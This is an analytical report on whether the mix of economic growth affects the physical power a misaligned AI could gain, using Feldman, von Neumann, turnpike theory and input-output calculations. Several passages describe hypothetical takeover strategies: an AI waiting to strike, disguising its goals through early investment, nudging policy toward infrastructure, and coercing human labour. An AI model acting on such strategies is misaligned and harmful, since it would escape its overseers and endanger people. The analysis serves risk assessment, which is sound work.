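# Does the Kind of Economic Growth Matter to the Power a Misaligned AI Could Gain?

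## The question and the two views

Artificial intelligence may make economies much larger. Most people who study that prospect ask how fast output could grow, while most people who study the dangers of AI ask whether the systems would stay under human control. This report connects the two topics by asking whether, if a misaligned AI sought power, some kinds of growth would help it more than others. A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would not accept.

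Two hypothetical economies start out alike and each grow fivefold, to the same total output. In the housing economy, the growth goes into housing, health care and retail. In the machinery economy, it goes into machinery, energy and chips. The question is which economy would give a misaligned AI more power, and when. Power here means the physical means to prevail against human opposition and keep running without human help, such as robots, weapons, factories, electricity and computers. The machinery economy plainly has more of these at first. The dispute is over how long its lead lasts and whether that is long enough to matter.

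The two economies have the same scale, meaning total output and capital stock. They differ in composition, meaning how they divide output and capital among uses such as housing, machinery, energy and computing. Capital goods are the part of composition that matters most here. These are products used to make other products, such as machines, factories, power stations and chips. Few industries make them. According to a study from UNIDO, the United Nations' industrial development organisation, American metalworkers accounted for 31 per cent of all gross private capital formation in 1958, and the construction industry for most of the rest. The general-purpose machine tool is an especially important capital good. It is a machine, such as a lathe or a milling machine, that an operator can set up to cut many different parts, including parts of other machines.

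Almost no one addresses the question directly, so this report draws the two views from writing on AI-driven growth and AI takeover. The main sources are Carl Shulman's 2023 appearance on the Dwarkesh Podcast, where he made the case for rapid conversion; Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), published by Forethought; the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* (2025); Ajeya Cotra's January 2026 writing about AI that could survive without people; and Damon Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). An industrial explosion is accelerating physical growth in which automated factories build more automated factories. Davidson and Hadshar write in the forum version of *The Industrial Explosion* that its dynamics have had "remarkably little attention". Whether one will happen is a separate question. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's interview with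 Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that Binder's work shows such an explosion is possible but reveals very little about how likely it is.

### Composition or scale

On the composition view, what an economy makes this year limits what it can make next year. Making robots requires factories with machine tools, motors, metal and a power supply, none of which a clinic provides. A shortage of machine tools is also slow to fix, because making more of them requires machine tools. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2* (2026) states this view best, though his work also supplies material for the other side. He argues that the United States makes too many consumer goods and services, and too little machinery and raw metal, compared with the mix of output that would grow fastest. It therefore could not switch to rapid growth immediately, even if AI did all the work.

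Know-how may be as scarce as equipment. In Cotra and Lee (2026), *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks it quite possible that the rest of humanity would take decades to restart the plants, because so much of the knowledge is tacit. Cotra replies that AI companies would have trained their systems on that knowledge by then, because it is profitable, or that the systems would be capable enough to work it out by trial and error. If Lee is right, a misaligned AI in the housing economy would lack skills as well as machines, and could not quickly buy either.

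On the scale view, any large economy already has what it needs to rebuild itself. Shulman uses the car industry as an example. Makers of industrial robots produce hundreds of thousands of machines a year and earn tens of billions of dollars, while car makers produce over 60 million vehicles and earn more than two trillion. He says that if car plants were converted to make robots, the same mass of product would amount to a billion human-sized robots a year. The arithmetic is right, since 60 million cars at about a tonne and a half each weigh as much as a billion 90-kilogram robots. Until the robots arrive, people could do the manual work, with an AI directing them through a smartphone and headset. On this view, the housing economy could also rebuild itself, because it has plenty of people and, presumably, plenty of cars.

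*AI 2027* tells much the same story in fictional form. Superintelligent systems convert existing factories to robot production, as governments converted factories to arms production in the Second World War, but faster. Binder observes in his essay for general readers that nothing in the machines themselves "needs to prefer an artillery shell to a dinner plate".

Shulman's calculation is about mass, though, which may not be the hard part. He says the scarcest component of a robot is its hands, which are expensive and made in very small numbers, and he expects production to grow once AI can control them well. That is a reasonable expectation about the eventual scale of production, but it leaves open how many months or years the change would take. Shulman notes that the wartime conversion took several years.

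The two views are closer than they look. Nobody on the scale side claims that conversion is instant, and Binder, whose work best supports the composition view, does not think the handicap is permanent. He projects that the American economy would double its energy output within roughly four years of full automation. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* (2026), he adds that a rapidly growing economy would approach the same long-run growth rate whatever mix it started from. Replying to a reader there, he distinguishes how fast things grow given what exists today from how fast they could grow once the capital stock suits rapid growth. The composition view is about the first rate and the scale view is about the second, so they could both be true of the same economy at different dates.

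### Repurposing and recomposition

The phrase "any economy can be rebuilt" conflates two processes, repurposing and recomposition. Repurposing puts an existing building or machine to a new use, such as when a car plant makes robots or a shopping centre holds servers. Recomposition changes an economy's mix by directing new investment, and doesn't require changing old assets such as houses.

An invented example shows how strong recomposition can be. Suppose that 10 units of an economy's capital make capital goods and 90 do everything else. If the 10 units double every year while the 90 stay as they are, the share devoted to capital goods reaches about 18 per cent after one year, 47 per cent after three and 64 per cent after four, without any clinic having to close. The speed depends on the doubling time, and a slow start delays the shift only a little if the doubling is quick.

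Binder compares the two processes in *Part 2*. He puts American fixed assets at roughly $50 trillion, most of it in housing, commercial property, retail and health care, which are overbuilt for an economy trying to grow rapidly. In his model, old capital can be demolished and its components used in new construction, and he varies the fraction of their value that survives the move. Even at an unrealistically high fraction, demolition brings the growth of electricity output forward by a few months at most, because nearly all of that growth comes from new investment.

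He gives two reasons. First, most existing capital is busy producing things that people need, and his model does not allow living standards to fall. Second, most of the surplus is housing and the like, which is of little use for building factories even when it stands empty. Only the second reason applies fully to a misaligned AI, because a system that had already seized control would have to maintain living standards only so far as it still needed people who could work.

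This seems to clash with Shulman's case, which rests on repurposed car plants, because the two men measure different things. Binder tracks the time until electricity output doubles, as a stand-in for the size of the whole economy. He even finds that letting consumers put off buying durable goods makes a negligible difference, since such goods are less than 2 per cent of consumption. Shulman counts robots, and converted car plants might produce a great many of them long before electricity output had doubled, which would be enough for some purposes.

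An economy that has spent years building homes also has a large construction industry, and construction is one of the sectors that Binder's fastest-growing mix relies on most. Unlike the finished homes, the industry's crews and cranes can move to factory sites within a month. The housing economy is therefore better placed than its stock of assets suggests, provided that it was still building when the redirection began. Growth in nursing or shop work leaves less construction capacity, although Shulman would point out that it leaves many workers.

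### One buyer and the whole world

Part of the scale view's appeal comes from everyday experience with money. A person who owns half a billion dollars' worth of apartments can sell them and buy 10,000 industrial robots at $50,000 each, a price Shulman gives for some of the better models. The composition of this owner's wealth hardly matters, apart from the cost of the sale.

The apartments, however, are still there, and somebody else now owns them. The robots came from a warehouse or from another customer's place in the queue. The sale added none to the world's stock, which grows only when factories make more robots than wear out. The whole world cannot make the same trade, because it has nobody to sell its apartments to. In theory, the $50 trillion of American fixed assets would pay for a billion robots at that price. At the current output of hundreds of thousands a year, factories would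 need more than a thousand years to deliver them. The world first has to build the machines that go into robot factories, and then the factories themselves.

In between, Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers as soon as AI can do human work, so the prices of physical goods would at first rise. High prices bring idle factories back into use. They also mean that each further dollar buys less, so a buyer that has grown large finds that its own purchases raise prices. *AI 2027* describes the same period from the robot economy's side. The robot economy grows faster than it could alone because it can trade with the human one, until it is just as large and has to procure its own raw materials and energy.

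How much the composition of growth hampers a misaligned AI therefore depends on how much the AI needs. If its plan required one laboratory and a few thousand robots, it could buy them in either economy, given money and a willing seller. If it planned to replace human labour throughout mining, power and chip-making, it would face the same limits as the world as a whole and would have to wait for the necessary equipment to be built.

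### Conversion time and the window for action

The two views disagree about which of two periods is longer. The first, conversion time, runs from the decision to redirect production until the new output reaches a stated volume. The second, the window for action, is the time a misaligned AI has before its developers correct or replace it, or a rival overtakes it. The economy's composition matters if conversion time is longer than the window. If conversion time is shorter, the AI has time to rebuild whatever economy it finds, so scale matters instead.

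The two imagined economies have different conversion times. Suppose, for illustration, that the machinery economy could supply what the AI needs within one year and the housing economy within five. With a window of three years, the AI succeeds only in the machinery economy. With ten years it succeeds in both, and with six months it succeeds in neither. So an economy's composition affects whether the AI succeeds only when the window falls between the two conversion times.

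The two periods need not begin together. In *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese governments order the factories built because each fears the other's weapons, and private investors put in trillions. The misaligned AI runs the programme with everyone's approval, and the conversion is largely over by the time it needs the robots for its own ends. Davidson and Hadshar argue in the Forethought note that many routes to an AI takeover depend on control of new physical infrastructure, so a faster industrial explosion would, all else equal, allow a takeover sooner. If people convert the economy for their own reasons, the housing economy's slowness offers no protection.

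### Why a misaligned AI might wait

An AI that still depends on human labour has reason to be patient. Cotra defines self-sufficient AI as a set of AI systems with enough physical infrastructure to keep making copies of themselves if every human suddenly died. Before that point, she argues, systems that wiped out humanity would be "taking themselves down with us", since nobody would repair the power stations or make new chips. She guesses that the present AI population needs tens of millions of people to sustain it. But she also thinks it plausible that AI systems could seize and keep control while people still did key physical jobs, perhaps under coercion. Dependence on human labour is therefore a stronger reason for AI systems not to kill people than not to rule them.

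*Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion using the economics of predatory government. Its model AI gives human welfare no weight and chooses between trading and stealing. It trades if people can punish theft. Even if they can neither punish it nor flee, a sufficiently patient AI limits what it takes because it has an "encompassing interest" in what people produce. If seizing everything stops production, a ruler who takes 30 per cent of a steady output each year has gathered more after four years than one who took everything at the start, and growth widens the gap. Even an AI with no long-term stake in humanity has some reason to pay in advance, since it cannot steal goods that do not yet exist and people could threaten to produce only enough to live on.

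Such an AI would want the economy to grow, and would gain something from growth in either imagined economy. But the restraint Thompson describes depends on human output being worth having. Once robots can produce the same things more cheaply, the AI loses little by taking everything, and growth in machinery makes that happen sooner. An AI that people trusted for advice could also influence the mix of growth by recommending the power station over the hospital, with arguments any finance ministry would find reasonable.

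Waiting also improves the AI's odds. The AI in *AI 2027* judges that it could attempt a coup early but that people might still switch it off, so it spends the next years gathering influence and factories. Yampolskiy, in *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, thinks a hostile system might wait years or even decades while it accumulated resources. Cotra, in another post, says takeover would be trivial once AI outdoes people at every measurable physical task and every country relies on an automated military. But every month an AI waits, it risks being found out, retrained or overtaken by a rival system with other goals. An AI confident of its position could wait for the housing economy to change, while one that expected to be replaced soon would have to act with whatever machines already existed.

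## What growth theory says about an economy's starting mix

In the 1920s the Soviet Union wanted heavy industry and could expect little foreign trade or aid, so it urgently needed to know how fast an economy could change its mix. In 1928 Grigory Feldman, an electrical engineer at the state planning agency, answered this question with a small set of equations. Hagemann (2022), in *Feldman and the Strategy for Economic Growth*, credits him with formalising the idea that a country must give capital goods priority in investment to grow faster. The model was little known in the West until 1957, when the economist Evsey Domar restated it in an essay. According to *Domar, the West and Russian economics*, Domar's rediscovery also brought the model to Soviet economists' attention.

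### Feldman's two sectors

Feldman divided production into two sectors, one making capital goods and the other making consumer goods. A new machine can go to either sector but cannot switch once installed. The planner's main choice is what share of new capital goods to use for making more capital goods.

Call the yearly output of capital goods I. V is the amount of capital that it takes to produce one unit of output a year, so a capital-goods sector with capital K produces I = K/V. If the sector keeps a share γ of its own output, K rises by γI a year, and I therefore rises by γI/V. Anything that grows in proportion to its own size grows exponentially, which gives

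I(t) = I₀·e^(γt/V)

where I₀ is output at the start and t is time in years. The size of the consumer sector appears nowhere in the formula. Houses and clinics do nothing for the growth of capital goods, so this is the composition view in its purest form.

Suppose the housing and machinery economies each produce 100 units a year, and V is 3 in both sectors. The machinery economy makes 20 units of capital goods and the housing economy makes only 5. If the housing economy now uses 90 per cent of its new capital goods to make more capital goods, and nothing wears out, its capital-goods output grows at 0.9/3 = 0.3 a year. It reaches 20 units after ln 4/0.3, or about 4.6 years. Over that time, consumer output still rises from 95 units to almost 97, because the consumer sector receives the other tenth of new investment.

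The housing economy takes 4.6 years to reach the machinery economy's starting point. If the machinery economy reinvested at the same rate, it would by then be making 80 units, and the housing economy would always make a quarter as much. An AI that controlled the housing economy and needed a fixed number of robots would get them 4.6 years late, but it would never catch up with opponents who controlled the machinery economy.

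An economy's starting mix also affects how large it later becomes. *Grigorii Alexandrovich Fel'dman, 1884-1958*, a profile on the history-of-economics site HET Website, gives Feldman's first theorem as a link between an economy's overall growth and the relative size of its two capital stocks. Both economies in the example start with 300 units of capital. In a year, the housing economy adds 5 units, or 1.7 per cent, while the machinery economy adds 20, or 6.7 per cent.

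The 4.6-year wait is sensitive to the inputs. If a twentieth of the capital wore out each year, growth would fall to 0.25 a year and the wait would lengthen to 5.5 years. The reinvestment share matters more. If the housing economy put only 30 per cent of its capital goods back into making capital goods, the wait would be nearly 14 years.

Consumers have a reason to prefer the lower share. *Simple Equations of the Fel'dman Model* (2019), a university teaching note, charts consumption under several reinvestment shares to show how long people must wait before a larger capital-goods sector lets them consume more. With V at 3, an economy that reinvests 90 per cent takes about 14 years to overtake one that reinvests 30 per cent in consumption. By then, its capital-goods output has grown 64-fold, compared with fourfold in the other economy. Few elected governments could ask voters to wait that long.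 A misaligned AI that did not care about consumption would not have this reason to limit reinvestment, so it might convert an economy considerably faster than the economy's human owners would have.

Nicolas Spulber's 1964 collection *Foundations of Soviet Strategy for Economic Growth* records that Feldman also urged a quicker remedy, which was to use existing capital more effectively until policymakers could raise the capital-goods sector's share of the stock. If machines stand idle half the time, running them continuously halves V, which doubles both the initial output and the growth rate. In the example, the shortfall would then be only twofold and close in ln 2/0.6, or about 1.2 years. All these figures depend on plenty of spare labour. That condition fit a peasant country and would fit an economy in which AI and robots did the work, but an AI still short of skilled labour would need longer.

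### Which capital can move

Feldman himself found it hard to separate the two sectors. In *National Income and Its Growth*, an English translation of part of his study, he insists on dividing production precisely before calculating growth. Many industries serve both sectors, which makes capital more mobile than his model allows.

Weitzman (1971), in *Shiftable Versus Non-Shiftable Capital*, accepts that houses and wheat fields are poorly suited to making tractor engines. But railways can carry building materials as easily as flour, and the same turbine can power a metalworking plant or a shoe factory. Railways and power plants start serving the capital-goods sector as soon as their customers change, with the same equipment.

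Weitzman therefore added a third sector that supplies the other two with freight, fuel, chemicals and electricity. He asked when a planner who wanted more investment should divert these inputs from consumer industries, leaving some of their plants idle, and concluded that it would probably not be worth it. In one of his examples, half of the capital behind consumer goods is in the shared sector, and the planner wants to raise investment from 5 to 30 per cent of output. Under a standard measure of consumers' welfare, the planner still does better to keep every plant running and put all new investment into capital goods and their suppliers. By his formula, that rebuilding takes a little over six years when V is 3.

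That conclusion depends on how much the planner minds a fall in consumption, and a misaligned AI in control might not mind at all. Suppose that half the capital behind each kind of good is in shared industries, such as electricity, freight and fuel, and that the AI uses all capital goods to make more capital goods. If it leaves consumers' supplies alone, it has to build new power stations and railways as well as new plants, and the housing economy takes 4.2 years to reach 20 units of capital goods. If it diverts those supplies from consumers, it has to build only the plants, so the time falls to 2.1 years, and consumption drops from 95 units to 80. All of the gain comes from the shared industries, because houses can't help produce capital goods, as Feldman assumed.

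### The fastest-growing mix

A model with only one kind of capital good is too simple for an economy that builds robots, because making robots takes motors, making motors takes metal, and making metal takes power. John von Neumann's *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (1945) allows for any number of goods, and it has shaped most later work on how fast an economy can reproduce itself.

Von Neumann described an economy as a list of production processes, each with fixed quantities of inputs and outputs. He counted a half-worn lathe as a different good from a new one, so nothing in the model can change its nature to suit a new purpose. He then looked for a mix of processes in which everything expands by the same factor each period. If process i uses a_ij units of good j and produces b_ij units, and runs at intensity x_i, an expansion factor α is possible only if, for every good j,

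α·(total of a_ij·x_i) ≤ (total of b_ij·x_i).

This period's output of every good must cover next period's needs, so the good with the lowest ratio of output to input limits how fast the whole economy can grow. The von Neumann growth rate is the fastest rate that any mix allows. Von Neumann proved that this rate always exists and is unique, though several mixes may achieve it, and that it equals the rate of interest. A good in surplus has a price of zero.

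Von Neumann assumed that twice the inputs give twice the output, that labour and natural resources can expand without limit, and that the economy reinvests all income beyond what workers need to live. He counted workers' food and shelter as inputs, so the fastest-growing mix of a human economy includes some housing. Once robots do the work, that mix no longer includes housing. Full automation therefore raises the growth rate while making the housing economy's stock less useful for growth.

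An example economy with only two goods, machines and power units, shows how an unbalanced economy behaves. Each year, one machine running on one power unit makes either one new machine or one new power unit, and nothing wears out. Unpaired items stand idle, so the fastest-growing mix has equal numbers of each. An economy with that mix splits its output evenly between the two goods and grows by 50% a year. The table compares a balanced economy with an equally large one that starts with too few machines.

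| Year | Unbalanced economy: machines and power units | Balanced economy: machines and power units |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 and 8 | 5 and 5 |
| 1 | 4 and 8 | 7.5 and 7.5 |
| 2 | 8 and 8 | 11.3 and 11.3 |
| 3 | 12 and 12 | 16.9 and 16.9 |
| 4 | 18 and 18 | 25.3 and 25.3 |

The unbalanced economy makes only machines for two years. Its stock of machines doubles each year, faster than in balanced growth, because the power units to run them already exist. It then grows as fast as the balanced economy and stays about ten months behind. If its six surplus items had been houses instead of power units, it would have had only two working pairs to grow from and stayed about two years and three months behind. An economy's surpluses therefore matter as well as its shortages. A surplus of power stations or construction equipment speeds conversion, but a surplus of shops does not.

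### The turnpike theorem

Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow gave the turnpike theorem its first full public statement in *Linear Programming and Economic Analysis* (1958). Khan and Piazza (2009), in *Classical Turnpike Theory and the Economics of Forestry*, trace the idea to a memorandum that Samuelson wrote for the RAND Corporation in 1949. The theorem concerns a planner who must take an economy from one set of stocks to another. If the planner has long enough, the best path stays close to the fastest-growing mix for most of the time, whatever the starting and final stocks. The theorem is named after the American toll motorway, which is worth a detour on a long journey but not on a short one.

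The unbalanced economy in the table also illustrates this. Suppose its planner wants as many power units as possible, even though the economy already has a surplus of them. Making only power units adds two a year and gives 28 after ten years. Making machines first, then growing in balance and switching to power units only near the end, gives 273. Over one year, starting with machines leaves 8 power units instead of 10. Over two years it makes no difference, and over three or more years it gives more power units.

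The reason is compound growth. At the prices that go with the fastest-growing mix, no economy's stock can gain value faster than the von Neumann rate, and a poorly balanced economy gains value more slowly. Each period spent away from the best mix reduces the final result by a definite proportion. A planner can accept a few such periods at the start and the end, but on a long path the losses from many would outweigh any benefit. McKenzie (1976) derives his results in *Turnpike Theory* from this accounting of lost value.

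McKenzie also distinguished three versions of the theorem, which Khan and Piazza summarise. In the version closest to Samuelson's original, paths with different beginnings and ends come together in the middle. In another, paths with different beginnings come together in the distant future, which supports the scale view's claim that an economy's starting mix eventually stops mattering. In the third, paths that begin with the same stocks but aim at different final ones resemble each other early on. An AI that ultimately wanted weapons and a government that ultimately wanted hospitals could therefore sensibly begin by building much the same things if both planned far ahead, and observers would then learn little about either's goal from its early investments alone.

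Turnpike theorems usually measure success by the value people place on what the economy produces or consumes, either at the end of the plan or throughout it. A misaligned AI with a limited window would more likely want to reach a certain level of output as soon as possible. *The minimal-time growth problem and 'very strong' turnpike theorem* (Panek, 2021) proves a version for this case, in which the planner must produce at least a stated quantity of every good in the shortest possible time. If the fastest path reaches the turnpike more than one period before the finish, it stays there in every later period except possibly the last.

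Panek's result assumes that doubling inputs doubles outputs, that nothing can be produced from nothing, and that the economy can discard what it does not want. On the turnpike, the economy must produce more of every good than it uses up, and no other mix may do equally well. The target must also be fairly close in its proportions to the fastest-growing mix. Suppose the growth factor is 1.8 a period, and each good's proportion in the target is divided by its proportion on the turnpike. The largest of these ratios may then be no more than 1.8 times the smallest. A plan that called for a huge number of robots and little else would not meet this condition. An earlier theorem of Panek's applies to more lopsided targets, but it shows only that the path stays near the turnpike except for a limited number of periods.

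That number does not grow as the target moves further away, which makes the theorem powerful over long periods. But the theorem does not imply that the number is small. If the economy needs three years to reach the turnpike and the AI has two, the theorem has no bearing on the outcome. The scale side can fairly use the theorem to argue that an economy's starting mix does not matter in the long run, but it does not show that the mix is irrelevant within a given window.

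Economists have relaxed some of the other conditions. McKenzie's *Turnpike Theorems for a Generalized Leontief Model* (1963) shows that when several mixes are equally good, the best paths converge on the group of them rather than on a single mix. Tsukui's *Turnpike Theorem in a Generalized Dynamic Input-Output System* (1966) proves that in a model with a limited choice of techniques in each industry, efficient paths lie exactly on that group for most of the planning period. Khan and Piazza extend the theorem to forests, where the only way to get old trees is to wait for young ones to age.

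Changing technology is harder to deal with, and AI would probably bring plenty of it. *A Twisted Turnpike* (Keeler, 1970) finds that some of the theory still holds when production methods vary over time, under further conditions. An economy might spend two years building the ideal mix for this year's robots, only for next year's robots to need a different one. Even with fixed technology, the best path can be unexpectedly complicated, as Khan and Mitra (2002) found in *Optimal Growth in a Two-Sector Model without Discounting*, using a model with a single type of machine.

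### What a head start is worth

Suppose that two economies grow at the same steady rate g, and that one starts R times as large as the other. The smaller economy reaches the larger one's present size when e^(gt) = R. The lead is therefore worth

t = ln(R)/g

years. The 4.6 years in Feldman's model came from this formula, with R equal to 4 and g equal to 0.3. Panek's proof contains a version with many goods, in which R is the largest shortfall among them, because the planner has to wait for whichever good is furthest behind.

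| Growth rate a year | Value of a twofold lead | Value of a tenfold lead | Value of a hundredfold lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 23 years | 77 years | 154 years |
| 0.3 | 2.3 years | 7.7 years | 15 years |
| 0.6 | 1.2 years | 3.8 years | 7.7 years |
| 1.2 | 7 months | 1.9 years | 3.8 years |

At a growth rate of 3 per cent a year, a tenfold lead lasts longer than a working life. At 60 per cent a year, compounded continuously, it lasts less than four years. Binder calculates a rate close to this in *The AI Industrial Explosion* for an automated American economy with free labour.

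If fast growth soon erases a poor starting mix, a government that steered growth into housing to deprive a future AI of machinery would gain less time than it might expect. But anyone who dismisses composition for this reason should also worry less about the economy's initial size. A misaligned AI that took over an economy a tenth as large as America's and could grow it at a rate of 0.6 a year would reach America's present output in under four years.

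A delay of 3.8 years could still be decisive if the window were three years long. There is also no reason to expect the window to stay the same length as growth speeds up, since whatever made factories multiply faster might also speed up rival AI systems and the work of people trying to regain control. If the window shrank in proportion to the delay, composition would matter as much as before.

A lead in size also lasts better than a lead in mix. An economy that starts with five machines and five power units stays 2.5 times as large as one that starts with two of each. In the table, the unbalanced economy also started with two machines against the balanced economy's five, but the balanced economy ended up only 1.4 times as large. The formula exaggerates the effect of a poor mix when the surplus is useful.

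The formula is too optimistic in another respect, because it holds only if the economy is growing at rate g from the start. Binder projects that American energy output will take about four years to double for the first time, although the whole economy could double in little more than a year once it had the right mix.

The delay can also be permanent. If making a good requires some of that good, as with machine tools, and an economy has none and cannot buy any, then R is infinite and no amount of growth will help. No large modern economy is in this position with lathes, but a single country might be with the most advanced chip-making equipment. It would then have to invent a substitute or find a seller.

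### Capital that has already set

Several economists have objected to treating capital as a substance that people can reshape at will. In *Capital and Its Structure* (1956), the Austrian-school economist Ludwig Lachmann argued that people buy each capital good as part of a plan to use it with particular other goods. A steel furnace is valuable because there is a mine to supply it and a railway to take the steel away. When plans fail, owners have to combine their goods in new ways, and some goods have no place in the new combinations. A machine's second-hand price gives some idea of how much this costs its owner, but no single price shows what happens when all owners do this at once.

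On Lachmann's argument, the housing economy looks harder to convert than it would if we only counted its useful machines. A lathe in a kitchen factory may be able to cut robot parts, but it needs suitable steel, a programmer, and another plant to make the joints. An AI that controlled the whole conversion might bring these together faster than thousands of firms guessing at one another's intentions, but it would still have to wait for the missing parts.

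In a 1953 article, the Cambridge economist Joan Robinson objected by asking what units could measure a stock of capital made up of looms, ships and blast furnaces. Economists usually measure it in money, but a machine's value depends on its future earnings and the interest rate, so the total changes when prices do, even if the machines stay the same. Samuelson became her main opponent in the long dispute that followed. In 1962, according to the HET Website, he offered a "surrogate" production function in defence of the usual method, and in 1966 he conceded the point.

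The objection applies to the comparison between the housing and machinery economies, because their capital stocks are equal only at the prices on the day they are measured. If investors suddenly want robots, machine tools become more valuable and shopping centres less valuable, so the two stocks are no longer worth the same. A total such as Binder's $50 trillion of American fixed assets therefore gives little idea of what those assets could make for a new owner with different aims.

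This criticism does not apply to the turnpike theorem, because von Neumann tracked each good separately, and fixed what each process could do with it, rather than adding capital up. The Nobel Prize *Award ceremony speech* for Samuelson similarly praises him and Solow for building a logical theory of capital without a single total. The best-developed theory behind the scale view therefore relies on recomposition, so the difficulty of repurposing a clinic is no objection to it.

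Leif Johansen in 1959 and Edmund Phelps in 1963 built rigidity into growth theory with what economists call putty-clay models. Before building a factory, its owner can choose among many combinations of workers and machinery (the putty). Once built, the factory needs a fixed number of workers for each machine (the clay). Feldman's model is similar, except that the owner chooses which sector the capital will serve. Under these assumptions, a sudden fall in the cost of robots immediately changes new factories but not existing ones.

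The economy then changes only as fast as new plant outgrows the old. If total capacity grows at rate g and old plant wears out at rate δ, the old plant's share of the total after t years is e^(−(g+δ)t). With growth of 3 per cent a year and wear of 5 per cent, that share halves in almost nine years. With growth of 60 per cent and the same wear, it halves in about 13 months. Rigid old plant is therefore a serious obstacle in a slowly growing economy but a fairly small one in an explosively growing economy, provided that the new plant can get started.

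Putty-clay capital therefore affects how fast an economy adjusts but not its final mix. That mix depends on the designs available to new investors, which are the same whatever earlier investors built. Most of Lachmann's argument also concerns only speed, since broken combinations of capital goods delay a conversion without changing what the economy could eventually become.

An economy's starting mix can affect where it ends up if the assumptions about new investment fail. For example, if returns are not constant, an industry that becomes more productive as it grows may keep an early lead permanently. Land and ore can't be reproduced as machines can, so an economy that had used up its best sites or deposits on housing might face permanently higher costs. The loss of tacit knowledge that worries Lee could have a similar effect, since an AI would have to recover that knowledge before the growth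 formulas applied.

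## Calculations from input-output tables

Input-output tables supply the data needed to apply Feldman's and von Neumann's formulas to a real economy and estimate how long its conversion would take. A table records what each industry in a country buys from every other industry, so the entry for aluminium smelting gives the electricity, ore and machining used to make each dollar's worth of aluminium. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. As Binder recounts, Leontief used his tables in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points.

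American military planners funded the tables because they were worried about a war with the Soviet Union and wanted to know how fast industry could switch to making arms. Binder, a physicist by training who works for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, asks much the same question about an economy in which robots and AI do all the work. His 2026 series covers how fast such an economy could grow in the long run, the transition to it from today's economy, and the gains from changing production methods without new inventions. He also planned a fourth part on more advanced technology.

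### The long-run growth rate

The method is easiest to follow in an economy that makes a single good, which serves as material, machine and spare part. Suppose each dollar of yearly output requires machines worth 80 cents, and uses up 50 cents of the good as material and 10 cents as replacements for worn-out machines. The remaining 40 cents buys machines for another 50 cents of yearly output, so the economy can grow by 50% a year. The growth rate is g = (1 − a − d)/b, where a is material, d is replacements and b is the stock of machines, all per dollar of yearly output.

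In the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder does the same for 398 goods at once. The list x gives each industry's yearly output, and the tables A, D and B give the materials, replacements and capital that each industry needs from every other. Output has to cover every use:

x = Ax + Dx + B·(dx/dt) + c

This is the material balance. The term B·(dx/dt) is new capital, meaning the buildings and machines that industries need to expand their output. The term c is household consumption. Binder leaves out foreign trade.

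To find the fastest growth, he sets consumption to zero and looks for a mix v in which every industry grows at the same rate g. Putting x = v·e^(gt) into the balance gives

(I − A − D)v = gBv

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a list unchanged. The left side is what remains of each good after materials and replacements, and the right side is what growth at rate g requires of it. In most mixes the two sides do not match, because some goods are in surplus and others are short. The Perron-Frobenius theorem guarantees that only one mix balances without calling for a negative amount of anything. Its g is the von Neumann growth rate. In mathematical terms, g is an eigenvalue and v its eigenvector.

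Tables A, D and B come from American government surveys of what industries buy, what equipment they hold and how quickly it wears out. Binder adds the public roads, water systems and power stations that private firms depend on, which raises total capital from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion. He then replaces the workers with $30,000 robot bodies, each of which does the physical work of about four full-time employees, and $425,000 shares of a data centre, each of which does the thinking of about 130.

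If equipment ran for the same hours as it does now, such an economy would grow at a rate of 0.56 a year and double in 1.2 years. If every plant ran around the clock, with pauses for maintenance, the rate would be 0.79. Accounting for costlier mining and energy and for construction time reduces that to 0.59. If people also consumed as much as a standard model of saving predicts, the rate would fall to 0.32, and the economy would double every 2.2 years. Binder lowered his figures somewhat on 9 May 2026, after making his assumptions about robots and computers more realistic. Davidson and Hadshar separately reached a similar rate in their Forethought essay, estimating that fully automated factories could copy themselves about once a year with current technology.

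In Binder's revised table, if robot bodies cost ten times as much and replacing a worker takes ten times as much computing, the growth rate at present running hours falls from 0.56 to 0.33 and the doubling time rises from 1.2 to 2.1 years. He somewhat understates this slowdown in his essay for general readers, where he writes that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not slow growth significantly. Growth would still be extremely fast by historical standards, but a misaligned AI that needed several doublings would have to wait nearly twice as long for them.

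Minerals make little difference because mining is a small part of the economy. Binder estimates that poorer ores would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02. Oil is a more serious problem, because building four times today's capital stock would use up most of the reserves. An economy that gave up fossil fuels and ran on nuclear power would grow at 0.50 a year instead of 0.79, and one that ran on solar power and batteries would grow at 0.45.

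Binder also calculated rates for 18 rich countries from coarser tables. Without Britain and Ireland, whose data gave implausible results, the average is 0.54 a year, the same as the American figure from those tables. Germany comes last at 0.39, although it is famous for its machinery, because the rate depends on how much capital each industry uses per unit of output, not on how large each industry is now. A big machinery industry does give a country a head start, but that has to be calculated separately.

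The fastest-growing mix is very unlike today's:

| Industry | Share of American output today | Share in the fastest-growing mix |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |
| Robots | not listed | 1.4% |
| Data centres | not listed | 0.5% |

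The first six industries make up about 10 per cent of American output today and 62 per cent of the fastest-growing mix. Machinery's share has to rise the most, 16-fold, so its output needs about four more doublings than the economy as a whole. Robots make up a small share, because most of the effort goes into the buildings, machines and metal needed to make them. Binder warns against taking the shares too literally, since prices would change greatly along the way.

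### A machine economy grown from a seed

Before modelling the whole transition, Binder works through a simpler case. Investors divert a fraction f of GDP each year to a separate economy run entirely by machines, which reinvests everything it makes. If K is the machine economy's capital and Y is the GDP of the existing economy, which stays constant, then

dK/dt = gK + fY

The first term is growth from the machine economy's own output, and the second is investment from outside. Starting from nothing, the machine economy has after t years

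K = (fY/g)·(e^(gt) − 1)

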